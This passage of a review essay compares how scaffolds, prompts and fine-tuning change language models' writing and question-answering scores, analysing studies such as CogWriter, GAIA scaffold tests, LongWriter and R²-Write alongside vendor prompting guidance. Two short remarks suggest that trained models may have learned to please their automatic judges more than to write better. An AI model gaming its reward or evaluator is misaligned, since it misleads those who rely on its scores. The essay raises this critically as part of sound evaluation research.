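Wan and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on one-off, range and recurring events. The shortfall is the distance between a model's single-pass score $s$ and a perfect score of 1. If the scaffold raises the score to $s'$, then

$$\text{share of shortfall removed} = \frac{s' - s}{1 - s}.$$

GPT-4o rose from 0.47 to 0.74, so CogWriter removed 0.27 of a shortfall of 0.53, or 51%.

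| Backbone model | Single pass | CogWriter | Gain | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 51% |

Both measures are higher for the larger models. GPT-4o gained more than GPT-4o mini, and the Llama model with 70 billion parameters gained more than the Qwen model with 14 billion. Ranking the four models by single-pass accuracy gives almost the same order, although their accuracies were within 0.09 of each other.

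Nearly all of the difference between models came from recurring events:

| Backbone model | One-off events | Ranges | Recurring events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.48 → 0.61 | 0.16 → 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.53 → 0.70 | 0.54 → 0.65 | 0.24 → 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.59 → 0.76 | 0.63 → 0.79 | 0.21 → 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 → 0.80 | 0.60 → 0.76 | 0.17 → 0.67 |

Every model gained 0.17 to 0.20 on one-off events. On recurring events, the gain ranged from 0.15 for GPT-4o mini to 0.50 for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o had scored almost as badly as GPT-4o mini in a single pass. The larger model could evidently work out the right weeks when a planning step required it. If code supplied the weeks instead, the weaker models might gain almost as much as GPT-4o, but Wan and colleagues did not test this.

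The gains can also rise or fall with model capability depending on whether the score counts missing text. With Self-Refine, Qwen wrote only 17% of the required units but scored 0.63 on ranges, which suggests that the accuracy scores cover only the units a model wrote. Multiplying accuracy by the share of units completed gives a rough score for the whole text. By that score, Qwen rose from 0.13 to 0.48, GPT-4o from 0.30 to 0.67, GPT-4o mini from 0.38 to 0.55 and Llama from 0.48 to 0.70. The two models with the lowest single-pass scores gained the most because they had left much of the text unwritten.

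Simpler scaffolds had mixed effects. Self-Refine lowered average accuracy for GPT-4o mini (by 0.03) and Qwen (by 0.01) and raised it for Llama (by 0.02) and GPT-4o (by 0.07). This fits the evidence that weaker models are worse reviewers, but GPT-4o's texts also shrank from 9,055 words to 4,641. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered Qwen's score from 0.44 to 0.27 and changed the other three models' scores by 0.04 or less.

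### The model that could not plan

Wan and colleagues also tried CogWriter on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it struggled to write the coherent, structured plans that the later steps need. They conclude that the pipeline depends on a model's own abilities and helps stronger models more. But they report no score for Llama-3.1-8B with CogWriter, so it is unclear whether the pipeline made the model's texts worse or failed to run.

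Llama-3.1-8B's single-pass results would not have predicted this failure. Without help, it completed 94% of the units and averaged 0.34 accuracy, only 0.05 below GPT-4o mini. CogWriter requires plans in a strict format, so the model may have failed at the format rather than at choosing the weeks. Llama-3.1-8B beat several larger models at a different kind of scaffolded task, revising short texts from exact feedback.

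This is the best evidence from writing tasks that gains rise with model capability, but it is based on four models from 2024 and one unscored failure. None of the four scored above 0.48 in a single pass, so the experiment can't show what happens when scores are already near the maximum.

The paper's abstract also reports that Qwen2.5-14B with CogWriter beats GPT-4o by 22% on accuracy, which does not match its table. The table shows 0.61 for Qwen with CogWriter and 0.47 for GPT-4o alone, a lead of 14 points, or 30% in relative terms. The 22% may mistakenly come from a comparison with GPT-4o mini, which scored 0.39, exactly 0.22 lower than Qwen with CogWriter. The claim also compares Qwen with CogWriter to GPT-4o without it, and GPT-4o scored 0.74 when it used CogWriter.

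### Question answering with tools

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a controlled test outside writing that covers newer models and a wider range of ability. It compared three scaffolds on five models. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning, with short answers that a program can check. The test used 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each.

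The scaffolds were:

- **Simple loop.** The model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- **Three roles.** The model plans, then acts on the plan, then rates the answer. If the rating is poor, it revises the plan.
- **Fixed plan.** The model writes a plan without using any tools, and a fresh call carries it out.

Before collecting data, Starace predicted that the scaffold would matter less for the stronger models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, excluding the 314 runs that ended in a software error.

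| Model | Easier: loop | Easier: three roles | Easier: fixed plan | Harder: loop | Harder: three roles | Harder: fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
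| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

On the easier questions, the prediction held within the Claude family. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku (the smallest model), 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus (the strongest). On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of all five models, at 28 points, compared with 26 for Haiku and 22 for Sonnet.

Similar gaps can have opposite causes. Opus did badly with the simple loop and well with both planning scaffolds. Haiku improved with three roles but lost accuracy with a fixed plan, which halved its score on the easier questions. The worked model of planning predicts this pattern for a weak model that follows its own faulty plans, but the result does not prove that explanation, because Starace did not check the plans or have a stronger model write them.

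The software error affected only the Claude models, and only with the two planning scaffolds. When Starace counted the affected runs as wrong answers, the gap for Opus on the harder questions fell from 28 points to 14, below the gaps for Haiku (20) and Gemini (17). Opus still gained more from moving to three roles than the other two Claude models did (14 points, compared with 11 for Haiku and 10 for Sonnet). It gained the most of the three under both ways of counting, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

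A second problem is that the simple loop had a full web browser and no text editor, while the planning scaffolds had a search tool and an editor, so some of the gain over the simple loop may come from the tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and four of the models had scores on the two that differed by no more than 5 points, except that Gemini scored 11 points higher with the fixed plan on the harder questions. Haiku scored about 25 points higher when it could revise its plan. Starace also left every model's reasoning mode off, so the results don't show how much planning scaffolds add for a model that already reasons before it answers.

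### Scaffolds built by a stronger model

Haiku had to write its own plans, but in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested scaffolds designed by a stronger model. Their tasks were multiple-choice questions about what people in a story believe or want, such as where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were out of the room.

A "builder" model received 195 sample questions with answers and wrote a program around a weaker "target" model. The program could contain prompts, rules, checks and ordinary code. The builder tested it on the samples, revised it and submitted a final version, which the researchers ran on 3,900 questions.

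GPT-5.4-mini answered 48.8% correctly without a scaffold. It averaged 76.3% across 57 scaffolds made by 11 builder configurations, and every scaffold helped. With the best one, it reached 91.2%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold, so a cheap model with a good scaffold could beat a stronger model without one. Scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself raised its score by 17 to 22 points on average, while those from other builders, mostly stronger, raised it by 27 to 31 points.

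Five of the builders also wrote scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started from a much higher score:

| Target model | Single call | Average with scaffolds | Gain in points | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.8 | 75.0 | 26.2 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.1 | 87.1 | 11.0 | 46% |

The weaker model gained more than twice as many points, but the scaffolds removed about half of each model's shortfall.

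The stronger model, Gemini, sometimes did worse with scaffolds. Its score fell from 98% to 96% on one of the four question sets and from 82% to 77% on another. It dropped in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and question set, while GPT-5.4-mini's score never did. A model that gets more answers right by itself has more correct answers that a scaffold or a reviewer can damage.

Qian and colleagues describe a "headroom law", in which the gain grows with the distance between the starting score and 100%. The correlation was 0.75, but part of that is automatic, because both the gain and the distance are calculated from the starting score. If scaffolds brought every model to the same final score, the correlation would be perfect, even if a program did all the work and the model's ability made no difference.

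Something close to this happened on one question set, BigToM. Both models scored about 50% without help, the same as guessing on two-choice questions, and about 90% with the scaffolds. But on average the scaffolds answered 94% of that set with code or fixed rules, without needing the model to reason. A program could similarly calculate which weeks of the diary need a market visit, but no program could write the rest of the diary that way.

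### Prompts for models that already reason

Two studies suggest that prompting a model to do something, which is the smallest form of scaffolding, helps less when the model already does it. Neither study involves writing.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, gave eight models 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered each question 25 times when told to answer directly and 25 times when told to think step by step. Among the models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step instruction raised the average score by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by only 4.4% for GPT-4o mini, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance.

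Among the models trained to reason, o3-mini gained 2.9%, o4-mini gained 3.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%. Their answers took 20% to 80% longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became less reliable, as the share of questions it answered correctly all 25 times fell by 13.1%.

The small gains for reasoning models fit the prediction that a thinking mode replaces part of a planning scaffold. But the test does not isolate the thinking mode, because the two groups contain different models with different training. The instruction to answer directly may also have exaggerated the benefit for non-reasoning models, many of which wrote out some reasoning when given no instruction.

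*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared two prompts on school mathematics problems. The simple prompt asked for step-by-step thinking. The detailed prompt told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, avoid outside common sense and show all its arithmetic.

| Model | Problems | No added prompt | Step by step | Detailed rules |
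|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

The detailed rules raised GPT-4o mini's unaided score by 7 points and GPT-4o's by 9, but did not change GPT-5's. Khan calls this a "prompting inversion" because the rules scored higher than the simple prompt on GPT-4o and lower on GPT-5.

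Khan's explanation is that the rules stopped GPT-4o from making unhelpful assumptions but made GPT-5 read ordinary English too literally. In one problem, Suzy's phone is a year old and Ben's is "two times older". GPT-5 took this to mean two years old when given the simple prompt, but with the rules it added two years to one and got three.

The benefit appears to rise and then fall as models become more capable, but only the fall is well supported. The rise from 7 points to 9 is only two problems out of 100, and Khan ran each problem once. The loss of any benefit on GPT-5 is better supported because it also appeared on 1,317 problems. Khan's analysis of errors is less reliable than the counts. It lists one case as a failure of the simple prompt even though the model reached the right answer.

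### Points gained and failures removed

A scaffold that removes the same share $f$ of every model's failures still gains fewer points for a stronger model. Its gain in points is

$$\Delta = f\,(1 - s),$$

which shrinks as the single-pass score $s$ rises.

Khan's simple prompt comes close to this case. On the larger test, it raised scores by 5 points for GPT-4o mini, 5 for GPT-4o and 2.4 for GPT-5, removing 36%, 42% and 39% of their errors.

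The two measures can also rank models differently. On GAIA's harder questions, the best scaffold raised Haiku's score by 19 points and Gemini's by 17. But Haiku had far more wrong answers to begin with, so the scaffold cut them by only 28%, compared with 54% for Gemini.

The better measure depends on how the diary will be used. If an editor will correct it by hand, points are the better guide, because each point gained removes the same number of corrections. If nobody will correct it, the chance that it contains no mistakes matters more. In the planning example, the scaffold raised the strong model from 0.95 to 0.97. If the diary's 20 or so checks were independent, that model's chance of passing all of them would rise from 36% to 54%. The middle model's much larger gain, from 0.45 to 0.72, would still leave it with almost no chance of a perfect diary.

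### How difficulty changes the trend

The experiments on other tasks show all three predicted trends. When Starace compared the three-role scaffold with the simple loop on GAIA's harder questions, gains rose with capability within the Claude family. Gains fell from GPT-5.4-mini to Gemini 3.5 Flash. With Khan's detailed prompt, they roughly rose and then fell as capability increased.

Difficulty explains part of the disagreement. With the simple loop, Opus scored 83% on GAIA's easier questions, and planning added almost nothing. On the harder questions it scored 56% with the loop, and planning added more than 25 points. A ceiling effect would produce this pattern, because Opus had many more failures to fix on the harder questions. GPT-5.5 still scored 76% on the harder questions with the loop, and its largest gain there was only 6 points.

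A low starting score is not enough for a scaffold to help, however. Haiku got more than half of the easier questions wrong with the simple loop, but three roles raised its score by only 2 points and a fixed plan lowered it by 22. Like Llama-3.1-8B with CogWriter, Haiku had plenty of room to improve but lacked some ability that the scaffold required.

How much a model gains from a scaffold depends on how much of the work it must do itself, as well as on the difficulty of the task. In CogWriter, the backbone model writes and checks its own plans, so a better planner gains more from the pipeline. In the experiments by Qian and colleagues, a builder model has already analyzed the task and code does much of the remaining work. The target model therefore has less to do, and the weakest model can gain the most. A model can also be too weak to benefit from outside feedback. In the financial question-answering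 test, a stronger critic's advice improved the 3-billion-parameter model but not the 1-billion-parameter model.

For writing, this suggests giving a weak model a finished plan and exact checks, and having only models that plan well write their own plans. Running CogWriter on Llama-3.1-8B with plans written by GPT-4o would test the idea directly.

### Models from 2026

No published test appears to report separate results for a complete writing pipeline with any model released in the second half of 2026. Tests on slightly older models from that year do not show a trend with capability. Song used only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the GEIS experiments used only GPT-5.4 as the writer. The exact-feedback test included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but it scored only requirements that a program can check.

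*MUSE* (2026) tests a story-writing system on four models. The system designs a plot, a setting and character profiles, then reviews each scene as it writes. It raised the average WritingBench score across the models from 84.42 to 88.00, which is 23% of the shortfall from 100. Removing the outline stages lowered the score to 85.75, removing review lowered it to 86.60 and removing the character profiles lowered it to 87.33. These losses total 4.3 points, more than the full system's gain of 3.6, so the steps must partly depend on one another. The average doesn't show whether the strongest of the four models gained more or less than the weakest.

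Consistency errors may be too rare to compare strong models. *ConWriter* (2026) tested a pipeline for keeping long stories consistent, using models from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4 nano. In single-pass stories of about 12,000 words, the overall error scores were 0.25 for GPT-4o mini, 0.12 for GPT-5 mini and 0.20 for GPT-5. The scores for individual tasks are either zero or close to multiples of 0.16, which is what one error in five such stories would give if the measure counts errors per 10,000 words. If so, the three models made about six, three and five errors in 20 stories each, and two or three chance errors could reverse their order.

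A useful test on current models would therefore need longer stories or more demanding plots, so that a single pass fails often enough for an improvement to show. It should run the same pipeline on models of several sizes from one family, with thinking mode on and off, and report the single-pass score at each level of difficulty.

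## Tests that set prompting against training

Training, unlike a scaffold, changes the model's parameters, so comparing a prompted model with a trained one gives a rough idea of how much the writing could improve beyond what prompts alone achieve.

### What a gain from training can show

Suppose a model scores 60 on a writing test with the best prompts people tried and 80 after training. The model may already have been able to write that well, and the training only changed which of its abilities it used. Or the training may have taught it something new, such as how a particular author builds a sentence.

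Let $S_{\text{prompt}}$ be the prompted score, $S_{\text{train}}$ the trained score, and $S^*$ the best score that any prompt, scaffold or method of choosing tokens could get from the unchanged model. Then

$$S_{\text{train}} - S_{\text{prompt}} = (S^* - S_{\text{prompt}}) + (S_{\text{train}} - S^*).$$

The first bracket is the hidden ability and the second is what the training added. Nobody can measure $S^*$ directly, because someone may always find a better prompt. The comparison between prompting and training gives only the sum, but other experiments can help to separate the two parts:

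- **Reach the same score without training.** If another method gets there with the unchanged model, the ability was already present. He and colleagues did this for length by blocking the token that ends a text.
- **Train the model on its own best work.** The model writes many drafts, a judge picks the best ones, and the model learns from those. The drafts contain nothing that it could not already write.
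- **Test on something the training did not cover.** If training on one author's books improves imitations of every author equally, it probably removed a general bad habit. If it improves only that author's, it probably taught something about the author.
- **Vary the number of examples.** A large jump from a few examples suggests a hidden ability, because a few examples can carry little new information.

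### Imitating well-known authors

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, used human readers to compare prompting with training. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all with or studying for a postgraduate degree in creative writing, to compete with language models. Each task was to write 200 to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Kazuo Ishiguro or Marilynne Robinson. The writers and the models received the same prompt, which contained 20 passages by the author, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen in the new passage.

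In the prompted condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote one passage per author, which gave 150 pairs of human and AI texts. For the trained condition, the researchers bought the e-books of 30 living authors and fine-tuned GPT-4o, or continued its training, on each author's work. They cut the books into passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each one, and trained the model to write each passage from its description. They kept the test passages out of the training data. This gave 90 pairs.

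The 28 writers then acted as expert judges, though never of their own work, alongside 131 lay readers. The researchers did not tell them which texts came from a model. Three experts and five lay readers voted on each pair, and the majority decided. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each group chose the AI text:

| Question | Experts, prompted AI | Experts, fine-tuned AI | Lay readers, prompted AI | Lay readers, fine-tuned AI |
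|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | 17.3 | 62.2 | 56.0 | 68.9 |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | 28.0 | 81.1 | 47.3 | 80.0 |

When the AI text came from a prompted model, experts thought the human text was better written in 82.7% of pairs. Lay readers had no clear preference, since 56% of 150 pairs could be chance. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text. The experts agreed with one another far more than the lay readers did, so their votes are more informative.

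The two conditions differ in more than training, because the prompted one includes three models and 20 more authors. The closest comparison uses GPT-4o alone. Experts chose its texts in 12% of pairs when it was only prompted, and about five times as often after fine-tuning.

In the prompted condition, the models answered a single request without writing an outline or criticizing and revising a draft. Planning would probably have added little because the prompt already specified the content, but a review step might have helped remove the platitudes and over-explanation that experts complained about. The study therefore shows the limit of one carefully built prompt with examples, and a scaffold might do better.

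It is also unclear what the fine-tuning changed in GPT-4o. It used 583 times as many tokens as the prompts, so it could have taught the model a lot about each author, but GPT-4o may have already seen many of these books in its original training. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing by which experts recognized AI text, which would require less new knowledge than learning an author's style. Asking a model fine-tuned on one author to imitate another would help decide between these explanations.

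### Length as a hidden ability

The evidence for a hidden ability is much stronger for length. In *LongWriter*, researchers investigated why models stopped at about 2,000 words. They trained three copies of GLM-4-9B on 180,000 examples, removing responses longer than 500 words for the first copy, 1,000 for the second and 2,000 for the third. The copies wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. The second and third training sets held 98% and 99.9% of the examples, so adding less than 2% more examples doubled the maximum length.

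The researchers then turned their scaffold into training data. GPT-4o answered 6,000 requests for long texts through the AgentWrite pipeline, which plans the paragraphs and writes them one at a time. They mixed these texts with the 180,000 ordinary examples and trained GLM-4-9B on the result, called LongWriter-9B. It learned to produce in one call what the pipeline had produced in many. The table gives its LongBench-Write scores and those of three variants:

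| Training data | Length score | Quality score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 48.1 | 77.1 | 62.6 |
| With AgentWrite texts | 78.6 | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| With AgentWrite texts, each preceded by its plan | 80.9 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| With long web texts and requests invented to fit them | 44.8 | about 76 | 60.4 |

(The paper prints 70.0 for the last quality score, but its other figures imply about 76.)

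LongWriter-9B could write between 10,000 and 20,000 words. This result and the experiment by He and colleagues suggest that the training mostly removed a tendency to stop early. The gain in quality is harder to interpret, because much of it came from broader and deeper content, which the model may have learned from GPT-4o, the stronger model that wrote the examples.

Writing the plan first made little difference. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned the planning from texts that followed a plan.

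Training on web texts, with a request written to fit each text, failed, although Chakrabarty and Dhillon succeeded with nearly the same method. LongWriter attributes the failure to messy source texts and requests unlike those of real users. Chakrabarty and Dhillon trained on published books, and their test requests closely resembled the training ones.

A further round of training on pairs of better and worse responses raised LongWriter-9B's average to 84.0, above GPT-4o's single-pass score of 78.6 but below the 89.1 that GPT-4o reached with AgentWrite. However, the two models differ greatly in size. Running AgentWrite on GLM-4-9B would show how much of LongWriter-9B's gain could be achieved without the extra training.

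### Training on revisions

AgentWrite has no review step. In *SuperWriter*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the output of a pipeline that both plans and refines. They then searched over different plans, drafts and revisions, and trained the model to prefer those that led to better final texts. They report that both automatic judges and human readers rated the model above larger ones. Song's mixed results for SuperWriter came from the prompting procedure alone, so they do not apply to the trained model.

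Liu, Zhang and colleagues designed R²-Write to teach a model to check its work, since models rarely do so when they reason about writing. They created examples with two models, a writer and a judge:

1. The writer drafts an answer.
2. The judge scores the draft against criteria for that request and comments on its faults.
3. The writer turns the comments into reasoning of its own, which identifies a fault and proposes a fix. It uses phrases such as "Wait, I found that...".
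4. The writer produces a new version, and the judge scores it. The revision is kept only if the score has risen.

The loop repeats until the score is high enough or the writer reaches a limit. The finished example includes the corrections in its reasoning, so a model trained on it learns to criticize and revise without a separate judge.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 requests. In this second stage, the model writes answers that receive a two-part reward, and training makes the choices that earn a high reward more likely.

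The answer reward $R_a$ compares the text with a high-quality reference. It is 1 if a judge prefers the model's text, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the reference. The process reward $R_p$ looks at each correction in the reasoning. A correction earns +1 if the fault is real, the proposed fix meets the criteria and the final text carries it out. If any of these fails, it earns −1. $R_p$ is the average over all the corrections, and the total is

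$$R = \begin{cases} \alpha R_a + (1-\alpha) R_p & \text{if } R_a > 0,\\ R_a & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 0.5$, the text beats the reference, and three of four corrections are good. Then $R_p = (3-1)/4 = 0.5$ and $R = 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$. If the text loses to the reference, the reward is 0 however good the reasoning looks, so the model cannot earn a reward by reasoning well and then writing badly.

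The formula penalizes false alarms heavily. With the same weight, a text that ties with the reference after only bad corrections gets $0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25$, below the 0 for a text that loses. Punishing false alarms is a sensible aim, because in the worked model of self-review they make review harmful to good drafts. In practice, the process reward also shortened the reasoning by about 20%.

These are the WritingBench scores, out of 100, for different kinds of training:

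| Training of Qwen3-8B | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8 |
| Final texts only, without reasoning | 76.7 |
| Ordinary reasoning from a larger Qwen model | 78.8 |
| Reasoning with corrections | 80.7 |
| Ordinary reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 80.2 |
| Reasoning with corrections, then reinforcement learning on the answer alone | 82.2 |
| Reasoning with corrections, then reinforcement learning with both rewards | 83.8 |

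The full method gained 12 points and came close to GPT-5's score of 85.9. Ordinary reasoning followed by reinforcement learning gained 8.4 points on its own, so learning to correct drafts accounts for at most the other 3.6. Rajaee and colleagues found a similar split in translation.

The small Qwen model also scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro (82.2) and Claude Sonnet 4 (81.8), which is a reason for caution about the scores. Its training used the same kind of model-written criteria and automatic judge as WritingBench, so it may have learned to score well with such a judge more than to write better.

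The comparison also leaves out a test in which Qwen3-8B revises its drafts using the judge's comments at inference time. That test would show whether training beat the revision loop that produced the training examples. RefineBench's results on guided revision suggest that a scaffold with a strong judge could do well.

### Learning to plan from rewards

*LongWriter-Zero* used no example texts for the main training. It started from the Qwen2.5-32B base model and rewarded suitable length, writing quality (as scored by a model trained on human preferences), and adherence to the required format without repetition. It trained one version to reason before writing and another to write directly.

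The thinking version started with quality rewards near zero, lower than the direct version's, because it first had to learn to produce separate reasoning and answer sections. It later overtook the direct version. Its reasoning grew longer during training, then levelled off. The researchers think that reasoning beyond that point, such as drafting whole paragraphs in advance, adds little and uses up space.

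The models were tested on WritingBench, scored here out of 10, and on Arena-Write, a set of 100 requests for which Qwen2.5-72B compares each text with those of six other models. The Arena-Write results are Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Version | WritingBench | Arena-Write rating |
|---|---|---|
| Direct writing | 8.04 | 668 |
| Thinking first | 8.12 | 1221 |
| Thinking first, after extra pretraining | 8.69 | 1447 |

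The measured benefit of thinking differs greatly between the two tests. On Arena-Write, the thinking version leads by 553 points, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about 96% of comparisons. On WritingBench, it leads by only 0.08 out of 10, about as little as Liu and colleagues gained by turning on reasoning in existing models. One possible reason is that the researchers built the quality reward on Qwen2.5-72B, which also judges Arena-Write. The thinking version may have become especially good at writing text that Qwen2.5-72B rates highly.

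Pretraining the model on an extra 30 billion tokens of books, reports and academic papers before the reinforcement learning raised its WritingBench score by 0.57 points, about seven times the effect of thinking. This part of the gain looks more like new learning than elicitation of existing ability, given the amount of text involved.

The researchers also tried training on examples, including the AgentWrite texts from *LongWriter*. This gave Arena-Write ratings of 964 without the extra pretraining and 971 with it. With reinforcement learning, the same pretraining raised the rating by 226 points. They conclude that stronger models gain more from reinforcement learning, while the quality of the examples limits what a model can learn by copying them. CogWriter found a similar trend with capability, but this one rests on two versions of one model.

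Three human annotators also compared texts by the final model, LongWriter-Zero, with texts by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They favored LongWriter-Zero but called more ties than the automatic judge had. On WritingBench, LongWriter-Zero scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 overall but lower on literature and art (8.4 against 8.6).

### Working backwards from good texts

Training examples taken from a pipeline's output are only as good as the model that wrote them. Several groups instead start from finished texts, many of them written by people, and reconstruct a plan that could have led to each one.

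Wang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, do this with a search. A model writes a first plan $z$ for a request $x$ and a good answer $y$. It then proposes new versions of each part of the plan, and a program keeps the version that makes the good answer least surprising to the model:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z}\ \text{PPL}(y \mid x, z).$$

Perplexity (PPL) measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. A plan that mentions a betrayal in the third scene makes a story with that betrayal more predictable. The model sees the answer while it improves the plan, so it could lower the perplexity by copying details from the answer into the plan. Wang and colleagues wrote the prompts to discourage this.

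They made 20,000 such plans, mixed them with public reasoning examples in subjects such as mathematics, and trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on the mixture to produce DeepWriter-8B. It averaged 71.7 across WritingBench's six domains, compared with 69.1 for the standard Qwen3-8B and 75.6 for GPT-4o. Training on the first plans instead of the improved ones lowered the average to 68.0. That comparison is better evidence for the value of planning than most here, because it paired the same texts with different plans. Removing phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait" from the reasoning lowered the score most in literature and art, from 70.6 to 62.0.

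Wang and colleagues also tried Llama-3.1-8B, which struggled to learn this kind of reasoning. The same model had trouble writing plans for CogWriter, so a weakness in planning may be hard to fix with either training or prompting.

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, apply the idea to whole novels. Their company, Pageshift Entertainment, took about 6,000 public-domain books and had models summarize each one by scene, by chapter and as a whole. In training, the model works in the reverse order. It receives a request, writes the overall plan, expands it into chapters and scenes, and learns to produce the original prose. They report that their model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in evaluations of writing quality, but that keeping a long book consistent remains a problem. Because the target is human prose, the model avoids copying the over-explained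 style that they criticize in chatbots. The gain therefore reflects both training on plans and training on novels, and separating their effects would require a model trained on the novels without the plans.

### Chinese stories and English stories

For *COIG-Writer*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2025) collected 1,665 Chinese texts in 51 genres, from martial-arts fiction to advertising. For each text, university students wrote a request that could have inspired it and a reconstruction of the writer's decisions about structure, style and plot.

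They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these examples, either alone or mixed with general reasoning data, half in Chinese and half in English. A control model learned only from 20,000 general examples. Four graduate evaluators compared the models' texts without knowing which model wrote them. The table shows how often each mixture beat the control:

| Training examples | Wins in Chinese | Wins in English |
|---|---|---|
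| 1,665 creative | 35.8% | 23.5% |
| 1,665 creative and 2,000 general | 42.2% | 30.0% |
| 1,665 creative and 10,000 general | 50.0% | 42.2% |
| 1,665 creative and 20,000 general | 62.8% | 46.5% |

The creative examples helped in Chinese only when the model was also trained on all 20,000 general examples, about 12 for each creative one. Without the general examples, the model wrote well-structured stories in stilted language and answered 12% of the English requests in Chinese.

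Li and colleagues treat the ratio of 1 to 12 as a threshold, but the experiment can't establish that. The smaller mixtures had less general data than the control, so they may have lost for that reason alone. The last row gives the fairest comparison, because both models had the same general data. There the Chinese gain is clear, but the English result, 46.5% of 353 comparisons, is close enough to half that it could be due to chance.

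The researchers suggest that English training data already contains plenty of creative writing, so a small collection of Chinese texts helped more in Chinese. If so, the training taught the model something new rather than bringing out an ability it already had. They acknowledge that the examples' focus on Chinese culture, or the lack of English examples, could also explain the difference between the languages. The experiment does not show that the writers' reasoning helped, because no model was trained on the same Chinese texts without it.

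## What developers report from deployed systems

Companies that train language models use scaffolds in their own products and publish advice on which parts to keep when a new model comes out. Most of this experience comes from coding assistants, but it covers newer models than most of the writing experiments do. Much of a product's scaffold is in its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every user's request.

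### A system prompt cut by more than 80%

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company deleted over 80% of the system prompt in Claude Code, its coding assistant, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and measured no loss on its coding tests.

One passage in the old prompt instructed the model to write no code comments by default, and to create no planning documents unless the user asked. Older models often wrote incorrect comments without the comment rule, so the developers accepted that the rule was sometimes wrong, for example when complex code needed a longer explanation. The new prompt instructs the model to write code that reads like the surrounding code.

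The old rules also conflicted with other instructions. In Anthropic's own use, a single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The model could generally work out what the user wanted, but it had to reason about the conflict first. Anthropic also found that examples of tool use limited newer models to a narrow range of approaches.

The developers moved some of the old instructions, those on code review and verification, into skills, which are files the model opens when a task calls for them.

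### Step-by-step instructions

In December 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025) still suggested that, for inputs over about 10,000 tokens, developers have the model outline the relevant sections and restate the user's constraints before answering. Its sample prompt for a research assistant also includes a final check that the answer covers every part of the question.

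OpenAI's *Model guidance* recommends that prompts for the later GPT-5.5 describe the desired outcome and leave out step-by-step instructions unless the exact path matters. OpenAI says that older prompts often specified too much because earlier models needed more help staying on track, and that with GPT-5.5 the extra detail can narrow the range of solutions the model considers or make its answers mechanical.

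OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66% in a sample of internal coding tests. OpenAI calls these ranges "directional" and tells developers to remove one group of instructions at a time, then rerun the same tests. *Outcome-First Prompting* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the guide to July 9, 2026 and overstates its novelty by describing it as inverting years of accumulated practice. The GPT-5.5 guide already recommended shorter prompts built around outcomes.

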